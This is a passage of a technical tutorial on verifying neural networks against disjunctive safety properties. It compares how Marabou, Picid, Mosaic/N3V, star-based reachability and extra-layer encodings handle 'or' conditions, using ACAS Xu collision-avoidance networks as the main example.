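net.addDisjunctionConstraint([[at_most(k, 0)] for k in (1, 2, 3, 4)])
net.addDisjunctionConstraint([[at_most(k, 1)] for k in (0, 2, 3, 4)])
```

The input limits go in separately, through `setLowerBound` and `setUpperBound`.

The original atoms are strict, such as y₁ < y₀, but this direct translation uses ≤, so Marabou can return sat even when the property holds. At an input where y₀ = y₁, the atom y₁ ≤ y₀ satisfies one constraint and y₀ ≤ y₁ satisfies the other, even if these two scores are the lowest and the network's advice is safe. If clear of conflict scores lower in one part of the box and weak left scores lower in another, the two scores must tie somewhere in between, because the network's outputs change continuously. The query is then satisfiable whether or not the property holds. In the 16-way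 expansion, this case was the one contradictory disjunct, "y₁ < y₀ and y₀ < y₁", which is no longer contradictory when ≤ replaces <.

The remedy is to leave out the two comparisons between safe scores. A violation requires the lowest unsafe score to beat both safe ones, so two three-way constraints are enough:

(y₂ ≤ y₀ or y₃ ≤ y₀ or y₄ ≤ y₀) and (y₂ ≤ y₁ or y₃ ≤ y₁ or y₄ ≤ y₁).

Now a tie matters only if an unsafe advisory shares the lowest score, which a cautious user would want to know about anyway.

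The inner lists can also hold several atoms, so the simplified DNF fits into a single constraint:

```
net.addDisjunctionConstraint(
    [[at_most(k, 0), at_most(k, 1)] for k in (2, 3, 4)])
```

All of these versions leave the choice between alternatives to the solver, but they can lead to different amounts of branching.

### What the solver does with the constraint

Wu and colleagues describe the solver's steps for piecewise-linear constraints in general, and the same steps can be followed for a disjunction.

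Before the search, Marabou adds helper variables so that it can choose a case just by changing a variable's bounds. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with y = max(x₁, x₂). The preprocessor adds a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, both at least 0, so the two cases become a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0. For the atom y₂ ≤ y₀, the helper variable is y₂ − y₀, and choosing the atom lowers that variable's upper bound to 0. A bound-propagation verifier puts these same differences in the rows of its specification matrix.

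The rewriting saves time because Marabou's linear solver works on a large table of equations. Adding an equation during the search requires recomputing the whole table, while changing a limit requires only a small update. Wu and colleagues measured that the rewriting cut the linear solver's running time by more than half. It also reduced memory use, since the solver no longer has to save the whole table at every split.

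The preprocessor then tightens bounds by repeatedly propagating them through all the constraints. A piecewise-linear constraint may become linear as a result, which lets the preprocessor remove it. This can happen to a disjunction once the bounds contradict all but one of its alternatives. The remaining alternative must then hold, so its atoms become ordinary linear constraints. If the bounds contradict every alternative, the query is unsat before any branching.

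A limit that holds under every alternative that remains possible holds for the whole constraint. In the pixel example, "0 or 1" implies that the pixel lies between 0 and 1. The example includes both limits explicitly instead of relying on the solver to infer them.

Suppose the bounds for property 8, in the version with two three-way constraints, are as follows:

| Difference | Lower bound | Can the difference be 0 or less? |
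|---|---|---|
| y₂ − y₀ | −0.4 | yes |
| y₃ − y₀ | 0.2 | no |
| y₄ − y₀ | 0.1 | no |
| y₂ − y₁ | −0.3 | yes |
| y₃ − y₁ | −0.1 | yes |
| y₄ − y₁ | 0.5 | no |

The clear-of-conflict constraint has only one alternative left, y₂ ≤ y₀, so it becomes linear. The weak-left constraint still has two, y₂ ≤ y₁ and y₃ ≤ y₁, so two of the nine possible combinations remain.

The single constraint with three two-atom disjuncts does better on the same numbers. Strong left and strong right would each have to beat clear of conflict, which the bounds rule out. Only weak right remains, so both of its atoms become linear at once and the solver has no choice left to make about the outputs. Simplifying a property by hand can therefore help even when the solver accepts the unsimplified version.

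The solver next searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints. In Isac's outline of the loop, if the solver finds a contradiction, it closes the current branch as unsat. If it finds values, it checks them against the piecewise-linear constraints. Values that satisfy these too are a counterexample; otherwise, the solver may have to split. Isac lists "lazy" splits among the main ways to keep the search small. For a disjunction, the solver need not try each alternative if its current values already satisfy one.

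Marabou's default procedure at this stage is DeepSoI, which replaced the repair procedure from Reluplex. It adds up how much the current values violate the piecewise-linear constraints, then changes the values, partly at random, to reduce the total. When the total reaches 0, the solver has found a solution.

If this fails, Marabou picks the constraint it estimates will most affect the total violation and creates a branch for each case. After every choice, it computes new bounds through the network, by default with the DeepPoly/CROWN method, which may settle more neurons or rule out more alternatives. When a branch closes, Marabou restores the earlier bounds and tries the next case.

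When Marabou explores the branch for one disjunct, its linear solver considers all of that disjunct's atoms together. It can therefore find a contradiction between them even when bound propagation can't refute any single row, and it doesn't need to split the input box or get multipliers from the user.

### Which parts of Marabou support it

The support table in Wu and colleagues' appendix has a "DNF" row, with a tick for every component except one:

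| Component | Supported | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | yes | simplifies the query and tightens bounds before the search |
| Network-level reasoning | yes | recovers the network's layers from the constraints and computes bounds through them |
| SMT core | yes | branches on the cases of piecewise-linear constraints and backtracks |
| (MI)LP interface | yes | translates the constraints for the solver Gurobi |
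| CEGAR mode | no | refines linear approximations of smooth functions step by step |
| Proof production | yes | records evidence for an unsat verdict that a separate program can check |

Disjunctions have no tick for the CEGAR mode (counterexample-guided abstraction refinement), and neither does ReLU, because that mode supports only the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. A disjunction of linear atoms doesn't need this refinement, because its cases are already exact.

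Marabou can use Gurobi instead of its own case search. It tightens the bounds, then passes Gurobi the whole query as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual way to express an "or" in such a program is to give each disjunct a variable that is 0 or 1, require at least one of these variables to be 1, and enforce a disjunct's atoms whenever its variable is 1. Gurobi then chooses the values of these variables. Wu and colleagues included this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries.

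A proof of unsat is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each split is a branching point, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. A checker can go through the tree without repeating the search. On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the others.

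That experiment probably contained no disjunctions. Properties 1 to 4, whose violation conditions contain no "or", make exactly 180 queries on the 45 networks.

Marabou also can't produce proofs in split-and-conquer mode, which divides a query among parallel workers. Isac's tutorial still lists this restriction in 2026. Users who need both speed and a proof for a long disjunctive query therefore have to split the property themselves and produce one proof per disjunct.

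### Why the worst case is still exponential

Keeping the "or" whole shortens the query but doesn't reduce the number of combinations. Two four-way disjunctions have 16 combinations, and a search that can't rule any out early may have to visit all 16. The neurons have their own combinations of cases, up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) in an ACAS Xu network.

How much the solver can prune depends on the property. The property for the system with ten backup channels and three limits per channel has 59,049 disjuncts in DNF, but Marabou can take it as ten constraints with three alternatives each. If the bounds show that one particular channel never breaks a limit, all three alternatives in that channel's constraint are contradicted and the query is immediately unsat. If the bounds rule out one alternative per channel, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain. If they rule out nothing, the search may have to check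 all 59,049 combinations and settle the neuron phases for each.

### What one search can save

The clearest saving is that Marabou reads the network, simplifies it and identifies the stable neurons only once, since this work doesn't depend on which disjunct holds.

Marabou can also delay splitting on the "or" until it has fixed some neuron phases. Suppose fixing phases divides the inputs into 100 regions. In 90 of them, the new bounds rule out all three alternatives of property 8, and in the other 10 the solver has to try each alternative separately. That makes 90 + 30 = 120 final checks, while three separate queries that each used the same 100 regions would need 300.

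However, separate queries may need fewer regions, because each gives the linear solver its disjunct's atoms from the start. In a shared search, the linear solver gets a disjunct's atoms only after the search chooses that disjunct. Until then, it can find values that satisfy the linear constraints but violate the "or", and the search has to continue where a separate query might already have reached a contradiction. If the solver branches on the disjunction first, it gets the atoms early, but the search then resembles the separate queries and shares little more than the preprocessing.

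Parallel computing also weakens the case for sharing, because a user with three machines can give each one a disjunct. Marabou can also run on several processors. In one mode, every worker tries the same query with a different random seed. In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou can divide the query by input range or by the cases of piecewise-linear constraints. It divides by input range by default if the network has ten inputs or fewer, as the ACAS Xu networks do.

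Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These figures measure the whole solver. They don't compare one disjunctive query with the same property split into separate queries, so they don't show which approach is faster.

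### Learning from failed branches: Picid

A shared search could save more if the solver recorded why a branch failed. Suppose it has fixed the phases of 20 neurons and reaches a contradiction, but the proof uses only the facts that neuron 8 is active and neuron 41 is inactive. Those two phases can never occur together in this query, so the solver can record the rule "neuron 8 is inactive or neuron 41 is active" and skip every later branch that breaks it. Modern SAT solvers, which decide purely logical formulas, depend on this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning.

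Clause learning would suit disjunctive properties well. A rule learned from a contradiction that uses no atom of the current disjunct also applies under all the other disjuncts. If the contradiction does use such an atom, the rule has to include the disjunct but remains valid. With separate queries, normally nothing learned in one carries over to the next, so the solver may have to find the same contradiction again.

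Marabou 2.0 did not have clause learning in 2024, though its developers were working on it. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds clause learning by connecting Marabou to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver. CaDiCaL chooses the neuron phases, and Marabou checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. When they don't, Picid works backwards through the proof to find the choices that caused the contradiction, then gives CaDiCaL a new rule that excludes that combination.

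The evaluation compared Picid with the version of Marabou that produces proofs. Each query had a time limit of 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC (a set of digit classifiers) and 30 minutes for the other two sets. The last column gives the average time for unsat queries that all the tested versions solved.

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved by Picid | Average unsat time, Marabou → Picid (seconds) |
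|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 124 | 139 | 647 → 256 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 253 → 90 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 780 | 875 | 115 → 19 |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 203 | 242 | 336 → 58 |

Picid was between 2.5 and 6 times as fast on unsat queries. Learned rules should help most on these queries, since the solver has to close every branch. On sat queries, Picid ranged from 4.2 times as fast to just over half as fast. On MNIST_FC, it found 30 counterexamples, while Marabou found 37. With 16 processor cores, Picid solved 154 ACAS Xu queries and 263 MNIST_FC queries.

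Picid's proofs use Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so independent programs can check them. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99.9 percent were valid. On one CERSYVE query, Picid wrongly returned unsat where Marabou had returned sat. A gap in the proof marked the part of the search where the error could have occurred.

None of these results tests clause learning on a native disjunction. Each MNIST_FC property is violated if any of nine alternatives holds, one per wrong digit. Picid does not yet support disjunctions natively, so Isac and colleagues split each property into nine queries, which means the 540 queries in the table come from 60 properties. The ACAS Xu set again has 180 queries, the number that properties 1 to 4 would give.

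Adding the missing support looks feasible because Picid already represents each ReLU's phase as a true-or-false variable in CaDiCaL. Each disjunct could have one too, and the "or" between them would be an ordinary clause, the kind of constraint SAT solvers handle best. Picid currently supports only ReLU, but Isac and colleagues expect it to be straightforward to extend to other piecewise-linear activation functions.

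### Reusing conflicts across related queries

A user who splits a property can still reuse some results from earlier queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou so that, when a query ends, it keeps the combinations of neuron phases found to be impossible. Later queries load these conflicts into a SAT solver, which uses them to close branches early or deduce more phases.

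A conflict from one query may be false in another, so the method needs a condition for reuse. Write X₁ and Y₁ for the inputs and outputs that the earlier query allows, and X₂ and Y₂ for those of the later query. Every conflict carries over if both queries use the same network and

X₂ ⊆ X₁ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁.

Elsaleh and colleagues then call the later query a refinement of the earlier one. A conflict from the earlier query also holds in the later one, because any input that satisfied the later query with the conflicting phases would also satisfy the earlier query with those phases, which the conflict rules out.

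They tested the method on three tasks:

- For 1,000 images of digits, they searched for the largest change to the pixels that could never alter the label. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- For a Lyapunov certificate of a spacecraft docking controller, they split the input box whenever a query timed out. On 491 queries, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. The version with reuse solved all 491, and the version without it solved 489.
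- For 70 images of traffic signs, they looked for a small set of pixels that was enough to guarantee the label. The average size of the set barely changed, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the version with reuse tended to reach small sets sooner.

All three tasks changed the allowed inputs and kept the output condition fixed. A misclassification is an "or" over the wrong labels, but the experiments did not reuse conflicts from one disjunct in another. The condition for reuse also rules this out in general. The outputs that satisfy "weak right beats both safe advisories" are not a subset of those that satisfy "strong left beats both", so a conflict from the strong left query may not hold in the weak right query.

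The query for each disjunct can reuse conflicts from the full disjunction, however, because every output that satisfies D₁, for example, also satisfies "D₁ or D₂ or D₃". A solver could therefore try the whole disjunction for a few seconds and, if it finds no answer, split the property into three queries and give each one the conflicts found so far. Elsaleh and colleagues used the same procedure for input boxes in the docking experiment, with a time limit of 5 seconds for the first attempt, multiplied by 1.5 at each further split. Their theorem also covers changes to the output condition, so the procedure would be sound for disjuncts, but they did not measure its speed in that case.

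They also added a "push" and "pop" mechanism to Marabou. A user can load the network and the input box, push the atoms of one disjunct, solve the query, pop those atoms and push the next set. This avoids encoding the network again for each disjunct, but the queries don't share any of the search unless the user also passes valid conflicts from one to the next.

### What front ends send to Marabou

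Many users reach Marabou through a tool that translates their specification, and that tool may remove the "or" before Marabou receives the query. Vehicle's compiler, for example, writes a separate query for each disjunct in both its 2022 and 2024 versions. Wu and colleagues say that Vehicle uses Marabou as its default verifier because Marabou's syntax is richer and more flexible than that of more specialised tools. Vehicle benefits from Marabou's support for atoms that mix inputs and outputs, but not from its support for disjunctions.

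One reason for this design is portability. Only the last step of the 2022 compiler was specific to Marabou, so that the developers could add other verifiers with little extra work. A query containing an "or" would have tied the earlier steps to solvers that accept disjunctions.

File formats may also have played a part. An older introduction to Marabou describes two ways to state a property, either as inequalities over the inputs and outputs or through Python. A tool that writes a plain list of inequalities can't express an "or". Marabou 2.0 added a reader for VNN-LIB, which allows disjunctions.

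CAISAR, another front end, first splits a property into the parts joined by "and" when translating it for Marabou. An earlier version then split each part again wherever it contained an "or". Bobot, in *[Marabou] Negate the goal*, a change to CAISAR's code, removed that second split and made the translator negate each part instead. For example, one part of property 8 is "clear of conflict or weak left scores no higher than weak right". Its negation, "weak right scores lower than both", is a conjunction. Bobot wrote in a note on the change that handling disjunctions is therefore unnecessary.

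This works well when the property is already in CNF. If the user lists the two safe advisories as alternatives, the translator has to rearrange the property before it can negate the parts, which brings back the 16 combinations. A user who wants Marabou to search the whole original disjunction can bypass the front end and build the constraint directly in Python.

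## Ways to avoid the full expansion

A user can keep a fast verifier without running it separately on every disjunct of the full expansion. A logic solver can generate the disjuncts one at a time and discard any that are contradictory. Alternatively, the user can compute the network's possible outputs once and compare them with every disjunct, or build the "or" into the network as extra layers, which leaves a single inequality to check.

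### Generating conjunctions on demand

Full expansion writes out every combination of atoms before the verifier starts. On-demand enumeration uses a SAT solver instead, which treats each atom as a true-or-false variable and ignores what it means. The process is a loop:

1. The SAT solver picks a set of atoms that together make the violation condition true.
2. An arithmetic solver checks whether those atoms can all hold at once, leaving the network aside.
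3. If they can't, the arithmetic solver reports which atoms conflict, and the SAT solver never combines those atoms again.
4. If they can, the neural network verifier decides the conjunction. A sat verdict ends the loop. After an unsat verdict, the SAT solver excludes that conjunction and picks another.

If the verifier returns unsat for every query and the SAT solver has no assignments left to try, the property holds. Researchers call this loop DPLL(T). Marabou's internal case search is related, but here the verifier can be any separate program.

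Take a network with one input x between 0 and 10 and two outputs, y and z. Suppose the violation condition has three two-way clauses:

(x ≤ 4 or y ≥ 8) and (x ≥ 6 or y ≤ 3) and (z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 5).

Full expansion gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conjunctions:

| Atoms from the first two clauses | with z ≤ 0 | with z ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 6 | contradiction | contradiction |
| x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3 | needs the verifier | needs the verifier |
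| y ≥ 8 and x ≥ 6 | needs the verifier | needs the verifier |
| y ≥ 8 and y ≤ 3 | contradiction | contradiction |

If the SAT solver first picks x ≤ 4, x ≥ 6 and z ≤ 0, the arithmetic solver finds that the two atoms about x conflict. The conflict doesn't involve z, so a rule excluding that pair also removes the conjunction with z ≥ 5. A similar rule for y ≥ 8 and y ≤ 3 removes two more, so only four conjunctions reach the verifier.

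The verifier could also add rules to the SAT solver. If it refutes y ≤ 3 on the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, z no longer matters there, and the SAT solver can drop both conjunctions in that row of the table. Without such a rule, the verifier receives the same input box twice and repeats most of its work.

### Grouping by input region: Mosaic

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid this repetition with a procedure called Mosaic. Its outer loop finds a consistent set of atoms and keeps only the linear atoms about inputs, which define a region. An inner loop finds the consistent combinations of the remaining atoms on that region and collects them in one DNF. The verifier receives one query per region, with a conjunction over the inputs and an "or" of conjunctions over the outputs.

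The example above produces two queries:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, with "(y ≤ 3 and z ≤ 0) or (y ≤ 3 and z ≥ 5)"
- 6 ≤ x ≤ 10, with "(y ≥ 8 and z ≤ 0) or (y ≥ 8 and z ≥ 5)"

Between 4 and 6, the first clause requires y ≥ 8 and the second requires y ≤ 3, so the region needs no query. Removing contradictory conjunctions reduces the total from eight to four, and grouping the remaining four reduces the verifier runs from four to two.

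The regions never overlap, because for any two of them, at least one input atom must be true in one and false in the other. The verifier therefore never explores the same input twice. Teuber and colleagues also prove that the queries together are equivalent to the original formula. Any violation makes some consistent set of atoms true. The input atoms in that set place the violation in one region, and the other atoms match one of that region's disjuncts.

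The properties need this generality because they are derived from proofs about moving vehicles. Such a proof shows that a set of actions is safe, and a controller that always chooses from this set is safe for an unlimited time. The resulting formulas for aircraft had up to 112 distinct atoms and up to nine levels of nesting. Some atoms were nonlinear.

### Why Mosaic remains complete

If all the atoms are linear, completeness follows from the equivalence, because a verifier that can decide every query can decide the property. Polynomial atoms need an extra step because the verifiers accept only linear ones. Mosaic adds linear approximations to the formula, keeps the original atoms, and sends only the linear part to the verifier.

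This can produce spurious counterexamples. In one of the test problems, a car follows another at distance p and relative speed v, and a state counts as safe to start from only if p ≥ v²/200. Suppose the linear approximation is the tangent to this curve at v = 50, which gives p ≥ v/2 − 12.5. Every state that satisfies the original condition satisfies this one, but so do some states that violate the original. At v = 30 and p = 3, the tangent requires a distance of only 2.5, while the curve requires 4.5. The verifier might return this state as a counterexample even though the property doesn't cover it.

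Mosaic checks a whole region containing the counterexample, because if it rejected only that point, the verifier could return another right beside it. The counterexample determines which ReLUs are active, and all inputs with the same active ReLUs form a polytope on which the network is a single linear function. Mosaic substitutes this function for the outputs and uses an SMT solver to check whether any point in the polytope satisfies the query with its original polynomial atoms. The SMT problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons.

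If the SMT solver finds a solution, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, Mosaic rules out the whole polytope and continues. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ such polytopes, so the process must end. Mosaic reports a violation exactly when one exists (Theorem 3 in the paper).

The approximations mainly save time. On a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, the run without them took 228 seconds, and the SMT solver rejected 5,658 polytopes. The coarsest approximation cut these to 87 seconds and 1,889 polytopes. A finer one took 300 seconds, possibly because it created more queries.

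### What the Mosaic experiments measured

The main experiment used networks for vertical collision avoidance. This system is related to ACAS Xu but tells pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. There is one network for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs and nine possible outputs. Teuber and colleagues counted the conjunctions at each stage, and three of the eight networks they tested show the range:

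| Previous advisory | Conjunctions allowed by logic alone | Consistent conjunctions | Queries after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more | 374.4 billion | 62,500 | 13,100 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 feet per minute or more | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

Discarding contradictions accounts for most of the reduction. In the last row, it reduces the count by a factor of almost 600 million, and grouping reduces it by a further factor of 3.5. The arithmetic checks for that row took 78,500 solver calls.

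The 39 trillion figure is an upper limit on what a rewriting tool such as DNNV might generate, not the result of a test. DNNV can't read polynomial atoms, so the two tools could not run on the same problem. Teuber and colleagues didn't time Mosaic with and without grouping, so the table shows how many verifier runs grouping saves but not how much time.

Teuber and colleagues still had to do some simplification by hand. The original formulas compared the nine scores with each other to find the highest, and nine scores have 362,880 possible orders. The team replaced these comparisons with atoms that state directly which score is highest.

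Their tool, N3V, ran on a laptop processor and covered intruders in level flight. Ignoring "clear of conflict" advisories, it proved two of the eight networks safe, in 0.28 and 0.35 hours. For each of the six unsafe networks, it found the first counterexample within 1.4 hours and took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list all the counterexample regions. One network had 49,428 of them. In one counterexample, a pilot who was told to climb is then told to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The safety proof for "do not climb" needed the SMT check because the linear approximations left spurious counterexamples.

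N3V took 87 seconds to find the cruise-control network unsafe, and 124 seconds to verify a retrained version outside a small range of very short distances. Six general-purpose solvers received the network and the formula as one problem, and none settled either case. Three timed out after 12 hours, one ran out of memory and two returned "unknown".

Enumeration on demand helps less when few combinations are contradictory. The property with ten backup channels has 59,049 disjuncts, all of them consistent, so Mosaic would still have to list every one. It could put them all in one query if they share an input region, but this is practical only if the verifier can check many output conditions in one run.

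### Computing the reachable outputs once

For this, N3V relies on nnenum, a verifier that works with sets of outputs. A network's reachable set contains every output it can produce from a given input region. If no disjunct overlaps this set, the property holds. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) describes the basic method, which computes the exact set layer by layer and then tests it against the unsafe regions.

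Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, made the method faster by storing the set as a collection of *stars*. A star consists of all points

c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ, where the numbers t₁, …, tₘ satisfy a list of linear constraints.

For an input box, each tⱼ can simply be one of the inputs. The verifier then needs three operations:

- **Linear layer.** It multiplies c and the vectors v by the layer's weights and adds the layer's constants to c. The constraints on t don't change.
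- **ReLU.** If a neuron could be active or inactive, the star splits in two. Each half gets one more constraint on t, and the inactive half sets the neuron's output to 0.
- **Comparison with a disjunct.** Each output atom becomes one more constraint on t, and a linear solver checks whether any t satisfies them all.

*NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool based on this method, reports that applying the linear step and adding the constraints both take less computation with stars than with ordinary polyhedra.

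The small network from the introduction has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and hidden outputs a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its reachable set for (a₁, a₂) consists of four stars:

| Active neurons | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ | 0 |
| second only | 0 | x₁ − x₂ |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the violation condition has three disjuncts:

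- D₁: a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.75
- D₂: a₁ ≥ 1.5 and a₂ ≥ 1
- D₃: a₂ − a₁ ≥ 2.5

Comparing each star with each disjunct takes 12 checks, and all of them return unsat. For D₂ with both neurons active, the atoms become x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, which is impossible because x₁ is at most 1. Each atom of D₂ can be satisfied on its own somewhere in the box, because a₁ and a₂ can each reach 2, but the linear solver checks both atoms together, as Marabou's does.

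A fourth disjunct would add only four more checks and would not require another pass through the network. In general, checking q disjuncts against S stars requires S × q checks after the set is complete. For ACAS Xu, each check has only five variables but can have more than 300 constraints.

This also makes it easy to add disjunctions to a tool that lacks them. When Teuber and colleagues compared N3V with NNV, the unsafe region was not convex, so they added a loop to NNV that checks several unsafe sets in turn.

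When a property is false, the exact set can also be used to find the inputs that violate it. The variables t still refer to the inputs, so the constraints of each overlapping star describe these inputs exactly. N3V uses these constraints to list the counterexample regions.

### When the reachable set is too large

Building the set is the difficult part. Each neuron that could be active or inactive may double the number of stars, although Tran and colleagues note that the number usually stays far below this worst case. Their exact method, running on several processor cores, was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. But the number of stars can still grow exponentially with depth, and each extra star must also be checked against every disjunct.

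Their approximate method keeps a single star. When a neuron's sum h ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the method adds a new variable a for the neuron's output, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h and a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

These enclose the ReLU in a triangle, so the star doesn't need to split. This method was on average 118 times as fast as Reluplex on ACAS Xu, but it can leave a property undecided. In the small network, the single star contains the point a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, although a₁ and a₂ are both actually 1 for that input. This point satisfies D₁ and D₂, so the verifier can rule out only D₃.

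Bak's *nnenum* describes a tool that combines the two approaches, using coarse sets for speed and splitting neurons into cases when it needs more precision. In the 2020 competition, nnenum was the only tool to solve the full ACAS Xu set, and it took less than 10 seconds for each benchmark. Brix and colleagues report that by 2024 nnenum could also propagate single upper and lower bounds, much as CROWN does.

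With this kind of verifier, an extra disjunct can take much more time than a few linear checks. If D₃ were the only violation in the small network, the coarse star would complete the proof immediately. Adding D₁ forces the verifier to split neurons, because the coarse star overlaps D₁. Extra disjuncts reliably add little time only if the verifier would compute the exact set anyway.

### Building the "or" into the network

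Bunel and colleagues showed that extra layers can reduce the whole property to one number. If g₁ and g₂ are linear functions of the outputs, "g₁ ≥ 0 or g₂ ≥ 0" means the same as

max(g₁, g₂) ≥ 0.

An "and" uses the minimum instead, which is a maximum with the signs reversed. These units can be nested, so the verifier only has to prove that one final output is never negative. The backup-channel property needs 29 two-way units instead of 59,049 disjuncts.

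A maximum can in turn be written with a ReLU, as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) encodes a single "or" by adding ReLUs. For example, "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃" holds exactly when ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) > 0.

Afzal and colleagues extend these sums to nested formulas. A sum of zero means "true" for an "and" but "false" for an "or", so they subtract each result from a constant before passing it to the next level. The number of added neurons grows linearly with the formula's size. Because the encoding includes a small tolerance η, a counterexample may miss an inequality by up to 2η, but a proof is still valid for the original property. With η set to 0.0001, they observed no false counterexamples.

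The cost returns when the verifier has to bound the new units. In the earlier example with y₁ = x + 0.1 and y₂ = −x + 0.1, the maximum is

−x + 0.1 + ReLU(2x).

Bounding the ReLU from below by a line of slope ½ cancels x and proves that the maximum is at least 0.1. This slope plays the same role as the multiplier λ in the earlier proof. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of only −0.9. When no slope gives a bound strong enough to prove the property, the verifier has to split, and splitting the new ReLU means choosing which alternative is larger. With many such units, the number of combinations can again grow exponentially.

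Afzal and colleagues tested their extra-layer encoding on 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. They compared it with a direct encoding in Marabou only on handwritten digits, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the other benchmarks. Marabou performed better with the extra layers than with the direct encoding, and α,β-CROWN with the extra layers performed best. They did not test splitting into separate queries, so the experiments don't show whether splitting is faster than adding layers.

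On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 13 percent of ordinary robustness queries timed out, compared with 41 percent of queries about whether the top two labels stay the same. The violation condition for the top-two property is a plain "or" of 16 atoms, so the increase can't come from nested "and"s and "or"s, which Afzal and colleagues suggest may be responsible. The property may be harder to prove, since it also fails when the second and third labels swap.

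## Choosing a route and checking the answer

The number of disjuncts left after simplification matters most when choosing a route. The other factors are network size, the number of inputs, the hardware, and whether anyone needs a proof certificate, a record of an unsat verdict that a separate program can check.

### A decision procedure

The user first simplifies the violation condition and counts the pairs of input box and disjunct. The user then goes through the steps below in order and stops at the first one that fits. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

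1. If someone needs a proof certificate, use Marabou's proof mode, or Picid for a network with only ReLUs. Send one query per disjunct so that several processors can work at once. Expect this to work only for networks of roughly ACAS Xu's size.
2. If the count is at most a few thousand, list all the pairs in one file and give it to a bound-propagation verifier.
3. If the count is higher but most combinations contradict themselves, generate the consistent ones on demand.
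4. If the count is higher and most combinations are consistent, keep the "or". Marabou can take it directly if the network has at most a few thousand neurons. For a larger network, build the "or" into extra layers and use bound propagation.

The number of inputs matters more for choosing search settings than for choosing a route. Splitting the input box usually works well for networks with up to about ten inputs, but splitting on neuron phases is the better default for networks with hundreds.

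A graphics processor helps most with large networks and long lists of boxes. Small networks can be verified without one. For example, nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2025 and 183 in 2026 without a graphics processor.

Users no longer have to choose Marabou for properties whose atoms mix inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, LinearizeNN, that compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. The benchmark's developers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, so every atom refers only to outputs. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances.

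The choice of verifier matters a great deal in step 4. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 random logical formulas, each an "and" of three-way "or"s, encoded as ReLU networks. The formulas have up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable instances. These networks encode only logical formulas, so the results are weak evidence of how the same verifiers would handle an "or" on top of a large trained network.

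### The procedure on three properties

**Two safe advisories.** ACAS Xu property 8 has three disjuncts on one box with five inputs, so step 2 applies. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in about a third of a second, while Reluplex took 11 hours in 2017. If a retrained network satisfied the property and a regulator wanted a certificate, step 1 would give three Marabou queries, each run on its own processor.

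**Top five of 1,000 classes.** Suppose an image network must keep the correct label among its five highest scores. The DNF has about 8.2 × 10¹² disjuncts, all consistent, which points to step 4, but the user can try a much smaller calculation before adding any layers.

For each of the 999 other labels, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's score minus that label's score. If the bound is zero or more, that label can never score higher than the correct one and is ruled out. A violation requires five labels to score higher than the correct one at the same input, so the property holds if at most four labels remain. If eight remain, only C(8, 5) = 56 groups of five need a query, and the user can return to step 2. If 20 remain, there are 15,504 groups. The user can then split on neuron phases and count again on each branch, where fewer labels may remain, or add the layers after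 all.

This count needs 999 rows, while checking that the whole top-five set never changes needs 4,975. With exact bounds, the count also succeeds whenever the larger check does, because if no outside label can overtake any member of the set, only the other four members can overtake the correct label.

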